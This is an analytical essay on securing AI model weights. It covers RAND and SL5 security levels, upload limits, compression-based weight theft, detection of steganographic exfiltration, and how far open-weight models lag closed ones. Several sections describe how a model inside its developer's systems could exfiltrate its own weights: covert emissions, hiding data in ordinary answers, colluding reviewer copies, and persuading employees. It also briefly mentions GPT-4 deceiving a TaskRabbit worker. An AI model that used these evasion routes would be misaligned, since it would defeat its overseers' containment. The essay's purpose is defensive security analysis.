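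The building requirements are harder to meet. The secure areas need an unbroken barrier of walls, floor and ceiling, with no windows unless safety codes require them. They also need shielding, because electronic equipment gives off faint signals that a well-equipped listener can use to recover information. The racks that hold the weights need their own shielding, which must cut the power of escaping signals by a factor of ten billion, partly because an advanced model might learn to send information out covertly through its hardware's emissions. A company cannot easily add these protections to a finished data centre.

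Getting suitable chips takes just as long. The standard requires AI chips that carry a secret identity fixed during manufacture, keep their memory hidden from the computer they are plugged into, and run only signed code. The chipmaker has to include those features before the design goes to the factory, so a developer that asks for them when the chips are already on sale will have to wait for a later generation.

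Even with money and foresight, a private company cannot investigate its employees as thoroughly as a government can, and no one yet knows how to reliably detect text or data crafted to manipulate an AI model. No part of the secure network may be open to the public, so the design suits a model used internally much better than one sold over the web. The design may still be useful, since a developer could hold its most dangerous model to SL5 and sell a weaker one.

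### What a developer says about its own security

RAND noted in 2024 that several AI companies had promised to match their security to their models' capabilities, but that none of their policies yet included concrete plans for doing so. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives more detail. Anthropic grades its precautions by AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 security covers opportunistic attempts to steal weights, while ASL-3 security is meant to protect against sophisticated non-state attackers. These levels correspond roughly to RAND's SL2 and SL3 in the attackers they cover, though the companies and RAND use different tests.

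Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it hadn't established that it did. The main security measures were limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for sensitive actions, controls on what software employees' machines may run, and a formal process for changes. Each has a counterpart in RAND's benchmarks. Anthropic said it expected its first attempt to be imperfect.

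All this is the company's own account. Under the policy then in force, Anthropic itself assessed whether its safeguards left the weights "highly protected" against non-state thieves. RAND's benchmarks call for outside testers much earlier. At SL2 an accredited third party should test the defences, and at SL3 an elite team should try to get in after receiving the system's code and an employee's credentials. But RAND offers the levels as guidance rather than as a standard, and a company that claims SL3 has no certificate to prove it. The SL5 standard lets a company's own security officer certify a facility, and it lists as an open question whether that gives real assurance.

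The aim has also become narrower. Under Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, ASL-3 was meant to provide strong defence against most attackers and some defence against states. The policy also used the term "containment", which covered a model moving its own weights. A later version dropped the reference to states at ASL-3 and mentioned only security against theft.

The February 2026 rewrite went further, separating what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The original policy had rested on what Anthropic calls if-then commitments, under which the company should introduce stricter safeguards, including safeguards against theft, if a model passed a certain level of capability. Anthropic made the change partly because one company might be unable to meet the higher security requirements alone, and it relied on RAND's finding that protection against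 top state operations was not yet possible.

This is a fair reading of RAND, and it is a problem for the optimistic case. The argument that security can hold an advanced system depends on somebody building that security before the system arrives. One of the companies most committed to the idea has concluded that it may not be able to build the highest levels of security by itself.

### When the model is already inside

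RAND wrote its measures with human thieves in mind. A model that tried to move its own weights would be an unusual insider, since it is already authorized to run on the machines that hold them. Running there does not by itself give it access to its own files, because the inference software reads the weights and passes on only the model's output. The risk grows when the developer also gives the model a job on those machines, such as writing their software or managing their storage.

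Some measures work equally well whoever is behind the request. A model cannot read out the weights through an interface that has no function for doing so. A trusted execution environment will reject an unsigned program whether a spy or a model wrote it, and neither can send the weights out over a network with no outside connection. One of RAND's tests at SL4 closely resembles the case of a model trying to escape. The security team places software inside the protected area that keeps trying to copy itself and contact a computer on the internet, and any success reveals a weakness in the defenses.

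Other security measures are much less effective against a model than against a person. Background checks provide no information about a model, and the threat of prosecution is unlikely to deter one. Guards, identity cards and phone bans control people and what they carry. These measures still matter indirectly, because a model that can't get its weights out by itself might persuade an employee to carry them out.

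Measures that depend on telling normal behaviour from abnormal are harder to apply. At SL4, every communication should match a short list of well-understood uses, and anything else should raise an alarm. This is practical for a system that answers questions, but much less practical for an agent whose job is to try new things, because its legitimate work includes unusual activity. RAND also recommends decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights on a badly secured server, which set off an alarm if anyone opens them. Many experts doubt that decoys work well even on people, and a model may have read about them in training.

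I worry most about the requirement that two people approve a change. It assumes that the author and the reviewer are unlikely to collude. If a model writes the change and a second copy of the same model reviews it, they may share the same blind spots or the same aims. A human reviewer helps only if that person has the time and skill to understand the code. RAND's rule that important changes must wait at least 24 hours has the same weakness, because the delay gives people a chance to object but helps only if somebody examines the change.

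The same worry applies to confidential computing, whose protection is only as good as the signed code. If AI systems write most of that code and do most of the auditing, the model is helping to design the security meant to contain it. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the code very short and having people check all of it, which RAND recommends for the most critical parts.

The SL5 standard deals with the problem mainly through the layout of the site. It expects powerful models to design and run research experiments. Those experiments would run outside the enclaves, in confined environments with few privileges, so a model could direct a good deal of research without getting a command prompt on the machines that store its weights. I think this is the most promising idea in the standard, because it doesn't require anyone to know the model's goals. But the developer has to resist giving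 the model more access, even when that would speed up the work.

### If a state keeps trying for two years

Even a finished SL5 system would not guarantee protection against a major power that wanted one laboratory's weights above almost anything else and spent two years trying to get them. RAND cautiously defines SL5 as a system that somebody "could plausibly" claim would thwart most such operations.

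The caution is reasonable because intelligence services attack computer systems often and have the tools ready. US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011 alone, according to press reports that RAND cites. Intelligence services have broken into one another's systems and into Iran's nuclear programme. They stockpile software flaws that nobody else has found, and because they have already paid for their tools, one more attack costs them comparatively little. Several of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public, so the public record understates the threat to a company. A laboratory may also have to guard against its own government, which can use courts and police as well as hacking.

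Defending every route to the weights for two years is hard because an attacker can keep trying. They might fail with a supplier, wait for a new employee with debts, fail again, and then get in through a careless software update.

Defenders of strong security mostly accept this, but answer that making theft slower and harder is still worthwhile. In support, RAND estimates that the leading state groups can run the kind of operation SL4 is meant to stop more than a hundred times a year, whereas even the most capable states mount only a handful of the kind SL5 is meant to stop. A laboratory that reaches SL4 therefore forces a state to use one of its few top-priority operations, and may keep other governments and criminal groups out entirely. Each extra step also gives the developer another chance to discover the attempt while it can still move the weights or shut down the connection.

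Delaying a theft also helps, because models become outdated. If a state needs two years to steal a model, it gets a two-year-old model, and the people who defend power grids and hospitals have had two years to prepare for what it can do. How much that helps depends on how they use the time. If a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, its theft in the second year may be nearly as bad as its theft in the first.

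I think the reply refutes the claim that security is pointless, but it does not support the stronger claim that security can hold a system indefinitely. It also fits a human thief better than a model. A foreign intelligence service has other targets and may decide that the weights are no longer worth the effort. A model that wanted to get out would be inside its developer's systems for as long as the developer kept using it, and each attempt might have little consequence for it unless somebody noticed.

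## How limits on outgoing data protect model weights

Model weights are very large files, and a network connection can carry only a limited amount of data in a day. This is an obstacle for anyone trying to send the weights out over a network, whether a spy, a dishonest employee or the model itself. Ryan Greenblatt proposed using it as a defence in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

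A model's weights are far larger than the answers its customers need, which are mostly text. A developer can therefore set a limit on outgoing data that is high enough for the answers but so low that copying the weights would take months. The limit works even if a thief has taken over every server behind it. The same approach would not protect most other secrets, such as emails or source code, because they are small enough for an intruder to copy in minutes, and a limit tight enough to prevent that would also stop the company's work.

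Greenblatt illustrated the difference in size with a guess about GPT-6, which was then years away. He supposed that its weights would take up 100 terabytes and that it would write a short book for each of the world's 8 billion people. With very good compression, all those books would take up about 10 terabytes, a tenth the size of the weights.

Greenblatt expects output to stay small mainly for an economic reason. A developer that spent far more on running its best model than on training it would usually do better to train a better one. A model should therefore handle at most ten or a hundred times as many tokens in use as in training. By a common rule of thumb, developers train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter (a single weight), so the total in use could reach 2,000 tokens per parameter. Most of those are tokens that the model reads, which don't have to leave. The possible range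 is still wide, and Greenblatt calls the ratio of output to model size the main uncertainty in the plan.

He noted that he is not a security expert. He gave about a 25 per cent chance that a limit could cheaply guarantee that nobody gets the weights out without physically entering the building, and about a 60 per cent chance that limits would at least be a useful line of defence.

### How long a theft would take

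The time needed to take a whole model out through a limited connection is

T = S / (k × f × E)

where

- T is the time in days;
- S is the size of the weights;
- k is the factor by which the thief can compress them first;
- f is the share of the permitted output that the thief can misuse without anyone noticing;
- E is the output that the limit permits per day.

As an illustration, a model with one trillion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 2,000 GB. If outgoing data is limited to 20 GB a day, a thief who uses the whole limit needs 100 days to send out the uncompressed weights. Compressing them 16-fold cuts that to 6.25 days. If the thief can use only 1 per cent of the limit without being noticed, the theft takes 625 days even with the compression.

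Taking over the whole channel would probably reveal the theft, since customers would stop getting answers. But a developer who relies on the limit alone has to assume that it could happen. Keeping the same model in for a year against a thief who can compress it 16-fold would require a limit of about 0.34 GB a day. That is roughly 57 million words of plain text, which would be enough for a laboratory of a thousand people but far too little for a chatbot with a hundred million users.

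### How far a thief can compress the weights

Developers often compress models two- or fourfold to run them more cheaply. A thief can compress a model further, because the stolen copy doesn't have to work until the thief has unpacked and repaired it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) measures how much further a thief can compress it.

Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. They then repaired the model using about 0.01 per cent as much data as the original training. It scored 54.9 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, compared with 56.5 per cent for the original. They call this 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

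A larger model, Qwen2-7B, did worse: compressed to about 1.5 bits per parameter, it scored 48.5 per cent, against 70.5 for the original, on an exam where guessing gets about 25. However, it received only a twentieth as much retraining, so the result doesn't show that larger models are harder to compress. Brown and colleagues suspect they are easier to compress, and suggest that Llama-3-70B might shrink 160-fold. They based that figure on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, and lacked the computing power to test what the recovered model could do. I would treat 16-fold compression as roughly demonstrated for one small model, and the 160-fold figure as a warning of what might be possible.

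They also modelled a theft from a service like ChatGPT, whose model they took to have 1.8 trillion parameters. The thief controls 200,000 of its 100 million daily accounts and can hide one bit of stolen data in every ten bits that those accounts receive. In the formula above, f is then 0.02 per cent. They assumed 32-fold compression, at which they expected the model to lose some of its ability. Putting their assumptions into the formula gives these times:

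| What each user receives per day | Time to take the original weights | Time after 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Brown and colleagues assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of detection each day. On the text-only service, the thief would then have about a 0.2 per cent chance of getting the original weights out undetected, and an 83 per cent chance with the compressed ones. They concede that a thief who moves more data per day might be easier to catch, which their calculation does not include.

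The kind of output affects how quickly weights can be stolen even more than compression. Generating one image a day for each user lets an attacker steal the weights about fifty times faster. A developer can avoid much of this increase by generating images and audio on separate machines, so that only text has to leave the machines that hold the language model.

Attempts to counter compression have had mixed results. Brown and colleagues trained a model to make its weights harder to compress, but gained only 3 to 10 per cent. Regularly rearranging the weights could stop pieces stolen on different days from fitting together. The team found an easy way to undo this for one layer of a model, although undoing it for a whole model looked much harder. They had more success with a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when a copy was made. The mark survived further training, but they didn't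 test it against deliberate attempts to remove it, and it helps only after a theft.

### How far a developer can shrink the answers

Developers can also compress the model's answers, which lets them lower the limit without sending customers any less. Greenblatt suggested keeping a weaker model, one that nobody would mind losing, on both sides of the limit to predict each token of the strong model's answer. The better the predictions, the less data has to cross the limit for the copy outside to rebuild the answer exactly. In a small experiment that Fabien Roger ran for the proposal, this took less than one bit per token. The estimate for GPT-6 had assumed 0.1 bits per token, which looked unlikely without further measures.

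In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of compression on a large collection of real chatbot conversations. A general-purpose model reduced the text to 18 per cent of its original size, and versions tuned to particular subjects reduced it to 9 per cent. Asking the strong model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible also reduced the compressed size, from 7.3 to 3.9 per cent of the original on competition mathematics problems.

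In the illustrative example, cutting the answers to a tenth of their size would let the developer lower the limit from 20 GB a day to 2 GB, so every theft would take ten times as long.

The ten bits in the paper's title refer to a more extreme method, based on the game Twenty Questions. Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, attempts a problem and then asks ten yes-or-no questions about its own attempt. The much stronger Claude Opus answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. Only ten bits have to leave the machines that hold Opus. Of the problems that Haiku had failed and a stronger model could solve, Haiku solved 23 to 72 per cent with this method on the easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 per cent on the harder ones.

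These figures make the method look better than it is. The 72 per cent comes from a set of only 12 problems. The researchers also let Opus see the correct solution while it answered, which it could not do in real use. Haiku achieved much of the improvement alone. When it answered its own questions, it solved 19 per cent of the school mathematics problems it had first failed, compared with 23 per cent with help from Opus. On competition mathematics, it did slightly better without Opus. The researchers did not test open-ended tasks, such as giving advice, which have no single correct answer.

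The ordinary compression looks more useful for now, but it works only if both copies of the weaker model make exactly the same predictions. Tiny differences between machines can garble a whole answer.

### Finding stolen data inside ordinary answers

A thief who controls the servers would probably disguise the weights, and could do so by hiding them in answers to accomplices who pose as customers. In this form of steganography, where "big" and "large" fit a sentence equally well, the thief's software could choose "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1, and the text would still read naturally.

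Adam Karvonen proposed an early check in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024), using a second language model to flag improbable text. A careful thief can get past this filter by encoding the weights in choices among probable words.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, developed a stricter check. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose among the likely tokens, and a computer generates those numbers from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can work out which token the model should have chosen. The check uses this in three steps:

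1. The service records every prompt, answer and seed in a log that nobody can alter.
2. A separate, trusted server picks some of these records at random and recomputes the choice at each position in the answer.
3. The server flags tokens that the recorded seed is very unlikely to have produced.

If the seed should have produced "big" but the customer received "large", something may have interfered, even if the sentence sounds natural. Checking an answer takes less computation than writing it, because the server can process a finished text all at once instead of one token at a time.

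The recomputed answer doesn't always match the original, even when nobody has tampered with it, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. In the experiments, about 2 per cent of tokens could legitimately have come out more than one way. A thief who wants to stay undetected has to hide the data in that variation.

The researchers tested the check on four open-weight models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, less than 0.5 per cent of the information in the output could still carry hidden data. They calculate that this would lengthen the theft of a 1 TB model from about one day to more than 200 days. In the illustrative example, a thief with 16-fold compression would need 1,250 days if f were 0.5 per cent. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as 1 in 100 in one place and 1 in 10,000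 in another, a 100-fold difference in the number of false alarms to investigate.

All this assumes that the thief has no control over the checking server, the log or the random selection. It also assumes there is no covert channel, such as the timing of messages.

A more serious gap for containment is that the check doesn't protect against a model that reveals its own weights as intended behaviour, as Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues state. If a model deliberately encoded information in its answers, the checking server would run the same model, get the same answer and find nothing wrong. This matters only for a model that can read its own weights, and the egress limit would still slow such a model down because it applies to all outgoing data.

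### Building the limit into the hardware

An intruder with administrator access can raise a limit on outgoing data that exists only in software. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for hardware to enforce the limit at the boundary of the isolated networks that hold the weights. The limit is meant to hold even if other defences fail and nobody notices the attempt to steal the weights.

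Under the standard, each developer sets its own limit, based on the size of the model and the attackers it expects. The standard assumes that the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and calls for other controls where that isn't true. To reduce outgoing data, it suggests deleting the model's written reasoning before sending out an answer, or putting the systems that need the most data inside the boundary. It also suggests having a powerful model send out only the plan of an experiment and leaving weaker models outside to carry it out.

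Greenblatt's proposal describes a building with thick walls, a single entrance and outgoing cables that physically cannot carry data quickly. Several independent devices would count the data leaving, so a thief would have to fool all of them. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that monitoring the traffic between an AI data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the centre's upfront price.

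RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a stricter design that uses data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. RAND thinks builders could start today with proven technology. But the centres would have fixed software and few connections, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use. Anthropic called its own limits on outgoing data "preliminary" when it announced them.

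### Where a limit protects less

Smaller models are easier to steal. In a later comment on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt wrote that the strategy looked somewhat less compelling because of a trend towards smaller models, particularly at OpenAI. He guessed, with very low confidence, that OpenAI's o1-mini had about 100 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, that is 200 GB. A thief who compressed the weights 16-fold and used all of a channel carrying 20 GB a day could take them in 15 hours. He added that such models do much of their work in private reasoning that doesn't have to be sent out, which partly offsets the problem. The largest models may also still be growing. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* uses an outsider's estimate of 6 trillion parameters for a model the size of Anthropic's Fable.

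The amount of text that models produce has also grown. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model takes up about 1 TB, so a limit alone would delay a thief by roughly one day. A developer can divide its customers among many data centres and give each centre a lower limit. But if every centre holds a full copy of the weights, a thief who has broken into all of them can take a different piece from each.

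Research also creates traffic, because engineers move logs, saved versions of a model and measurements of its inner workings, which can be far larger than text. Greenblatt suggested that researchers who use a model heavily should work on machines next to it, behind a second limit, because much of their data never needs to leave those machines. This is harder for a company whose researchers work in several cities.

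Network limits don't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building on a disk. Two terabytes fit on a drive the size of a matchbox. Greenblatt suggests searching people as they leave and having them work in groups of five who watch one another. Even though physical theft would still be possible, he thinks forcing thieves to come in person would be a big win.

Some kinds of harm require sending out very little data. A thief who has taken over the servers can run the model there, without the developer's monitoring, instead of copying the weights out. Greenblatt considers this much less bad than losing the weights, since the developer may eventually notice and stop it, but he thinks it could still cause huge problems. A model with internet access can also do damage through its permitted output. For example, GPT-4's message to the TaskRabbit worker was too short for any workable limit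 to have stopped it.

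## The argument that closing some laboratories does not stop the capability from spreading

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, together with the weights of Llama 3.1, then Meta's most capable model. Some people wanted American companies to keep their weights closed so that China could not get them. Zuckerberg replied that this wouldn't work because rival states are good at espionage, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies are nowhere near secure enough to prevent theft. If every model were closed, he argued, a few large companies and America's adversaries would have the best AI, while start-ups, universities and small businesses would go without.

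RAND's experts thought an average technology company had little chance of stopping a leading state from stealing its models, so his premise about security was reasonable. But a government that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself. The theft adds one holder, whereas publishing the model gives it to everybody, including criminals who could never have stolen it.

Meta has become more selective since then. A year after the letter, Zuckerberg wrote that the risks of superintelligence meant Meta would have to be careful about which models it published (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). In April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark, which customers can use only through Meta's own service. Meta may also have had commercial reasons. Still, the letter's argument about spies would apply at least as strongly to a superintelligence, which states would want even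 more, so Zuckerberg now seems to accept that the risk of theft isn't always a sufficient reason to publish.

### Why one company's security buys limited time

The argument is stronger without the spies. Suppose that one developer's security never fails. Other companies are working on the same problems, and some of them publish their weights because it wins them users. Chinese developers gave up revenue this way but gained trust and worldwide adoption, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The time before a capability gets out of its first developer's control is then

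T = min(T₁, T₂)

where

- T₁ is the time until somebody steals or leaks the first developer's weights;
- T₂ is the time until somebody else publishes a model that is just as capable.

An egress limit might delay a thief by 625 days. But if a rival publishes an equivalent after four months, the limit keeps the capability scarce for only about 120 days, and a limit ten times stricter would not extend that period.

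This calculation is about a capability, not a particular system. If the worry is that one model has dangerous aims and might escape, its developer's security matters as much as before, because a rival's publication doesn't release that model. The formula also treats the two times as independent, which isn't quite right, because followers catch up partly by learning from the leader. A leader that shares less can therefore lengthen T₂ as well as T₁.

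### How far behind the published models are

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many standard tests into one score. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the world's leading model was not clearly better. The lag was the number of days since that date.

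Epoch's estimate of the lag depends heavily on how it defines catching up. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 per cent of those recalculations, a threshold that favours open models. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in April 2026, scored 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0), then eight months old, but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), then five months old.

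Epoch gives two reasons why even six months may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers aim more directly at the public tests. Closed developers also keep some of their best models to themselves, so outsiders cannot test and score them.

A general score could hide a much larger or smaller gap in a dangerous skill. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore measured hacking ability directly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. It tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (also called Zhipu) and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in two ways:

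- On 70 separate tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.
- On a simulated company network, each model had ten attempts at a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had not been among the leaders in hacking.

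V4-Pro's result on the network suggests that seven months is too low an upper limit for that model. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations, and none has active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. AISI estimates that one full attempt at the network cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

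AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its figures whether open models would match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April. The next major open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, did not match them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. On a set of 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser, the leading US models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, which only a few closed models had done before.

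More recent estimates are a little longer than AISI's. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2's overall ability to be similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months on hacking as of October 2026, for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. AISI and Epoch use different tests, so the longer estimate doesn't show that the gap has widened. Together, the published figures suggest a lag of four to seven months, counted from a closed model's launch and not from the day its developer first had it.

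### Learning from a rival's answers

Followers can keep up through distillation, among other ways. They collect a stronger model's answers through ordinary paid accounts and train their own model on them. Limiting outgoing data doesn't help much, because the service has to send answers to its customers.

This became a diplomatic dispute in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the US government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, to develop Kimi K3. He also alleged that Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia chips through Thailand. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports that the US government threatened sanctions over what it called theft on an industrial scale. Moonshot has said that Kimi K3's improvements came from original changes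 to its architecture.

The public evidence doesn't settle how much Moonshot copied. The Japanese news site ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) reports doubts about the timing, since by its account Fable had been public for only 15 days when Moonshot previewed Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* finds support for the distillation accusation in the hacking tests. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced help with cyberattacks, so a model distilled from Claude would have been trained on few such answers and might be good at programming but weak at hacking, as Kimi K3 is. But the scores would be the same if Moonshot had just done less training on hacking. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* favours strong action against Chinese developers, but concedes that nobody knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation.

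If The Decoder's explanation is right, it supports the case for closed development. Distillers can copy only what a service shows them, so a developer that withholds a dangerous skill from its customers also makes that skill harder to copy.

Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Developers have since become better at blocking it. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, in The Business Times, reports, citing an anonymous source, that Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5 partly because these safeguards were working. But the defences still have gaps. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenAI's systems that could have made distillation cheaper.

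Distillation also helps with only part of training a model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model for particular tasks (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). Pretraining, the earlier and much larger stage, builds the model's basic abilities and needs a great deal of computing power. A company without the chips for pretraining can't make up for that lack by collecting answers from a rival's model.

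### Ideas that fit in a conversation

Followers can also learn how the leader trains its models. RAND has extended its work on weights to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains why these are harder to protect than weights. A company can put its weights on a few guarded servers, but an insight exists in code, documents, messages and the heads of the people who work with it. It can leak through a chat at a conference or a screen that a visitor sees.

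Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways an attacker might obtain an insight. The experts they consulted rated spying through people and exploiting weaknesses in the defender's staffing and procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. An attacker who wants the weights needs an insider with the right access, but many employees know something about the methods and may reveal it unintentionally.

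The report sets out five security levels for insights, to match the five for weights. The first two are mostly good practice that many companies may already follow. The third adds a formal system for classifying information, a programme against insider threats and separate networks. At the two highest levels, researchers would work in isolated, shielded rooms, undergo government-standard vetting, and accept restrictions on travel and on whom they talk to. The main principle throughout is compartmentalization, meaning each person learns only what their job requires and very few know the whole method.

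That would greatly hinder research, because people in different compartments can't easily combine ideas or spot one another's mistakes. RAND expects the conflict between security and productivity to be sharper for insights than for weights, though it says the problem is "not intractable" and that companies could greatly reduce the risk. Secrecy also doesn't prevent independent discovery. Researchers elsewhere read the same scientific literature, and once they learn that a rival has managed something, they know it is worth trying.

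### Falling costs

Better methods make it cheaper to reach a given level of ability. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If the price of computing stays the same, the cost after t months is

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/8)

where C₀ is the cost to the first developer. Taking the reported $78 million for GPT-4 as C₀, a developer could match its performance for about $28 million after one year, $10 million after two and $1.2 million after four. These are illustrations, because the trend is an average and may not continue. They also assume that the follower learns about the improvements. If a leader discovers a better method and keeps it secret, only the leader's costs fall.

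Running a model gets cheaper too. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

As training gets cheaper, any fixed level of ability eventually comes within almost everyone's reach. Followers don't necessarily get closer to the leader, who can use the same savings to train something better. People who care about one country's lead over another can therefore take some comfort in a stable gap. But for people who worry about a particular threshold, such as a model being able to sustain itself on stolen servers, a stable gap is only the delay between the leader crossing it and others following.

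### Using the delay to prepare

People who accept this argument usually recommend strengthening defences before the capability spreads. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, called the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer" in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*. AISI similarly describes the lag in hacking ability as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed models, who can use them to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. Semafor's technology editor drew a similar conclusion from the dispute over Kimi K3, arguing that nobody can stop software at a border and that countries should harden their own defences.

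Open-weight models can help defenders. When OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, the defenders used open-weight models to fend them off, according to The Decoder. A company can also run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending sensitive data to anyone else, and no supplier can later change it or take it away.

Hardening is slow, though, and the repairs can help an attacker. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, after the developers had published the fixes but before users had received them. Software is also easier to harden than physical defenses. A browser company can send a repair to everyone in days, but nobody can update a hospital's stock of vaccines or replace the locks on a power station that quickly.

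The buffer argument supports temporary closed development, which is awkward for Zuckerberg's side because the argument began as a reason to think closure is futile. Defenders get their months of buffer only because the leading developers keep their weights closed. If the most capable developer published its model on the first day, attackers and defenders would receive it together and there would be no buffer.

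The idea of marginal risk helps to decide which models are worth withholding. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, proposed judging a published model by the harm it adds to what people could already do with other technology. An analyst starts with a specific threat, such as an attack on computer networks, and works out how serious it is without the model and how well existing defences cope. The analyst then looks for evidence that the model makes the threat worse, asks how easily defences could adapt, and states the assumptions. The paper found that research at the time was not good enough to measure the marginal risk of open models.

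This is a sensible correction to studies that show only that a model can do something harmful. If a search engine gives the same help, withholding the model achieves little. But the result depends on what the model is compared with. Kimi K3 looks like a modest step up from GLM-5.2, from 24 to 32 per cent on the test with Chrome's flaws, but a much larger one when compared with a world with no open-weight models. If each publisher compares its model only with the last one published, no single release may ever look dangerous, however capable the models become.

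### How much a few months are worth

Several months can matter a lot when models are improving quickly. In Epoch's figures, a four-month lag corresponded to 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In hacking, a few months separated a model that couldn't take full control through any of the Chrome flaws in a test from models that could do so through about half of them. A defender who can use the stronger model during that period has a considerable advantage over an attacker who can't.

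The lag might also stop being stable if AI systems take over much of the work of improving AI. Transformer argues that a short lead in computing power could then become permanent. This is speculative, since nobody has observed the process in full. A lasting lead could help keep the capability from spreading, but the leader would also have a more dangerous system to contain.

A shortage of chips is already slowing the followers down. Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors in leaked remarks that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. People familiar with the companies told The Business Times that GLM-5.5 might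 now be delayed to early 2027 or later, and that Moonshot could need a year or more between major models, instead of six months, if it lost all its overseas computing power.

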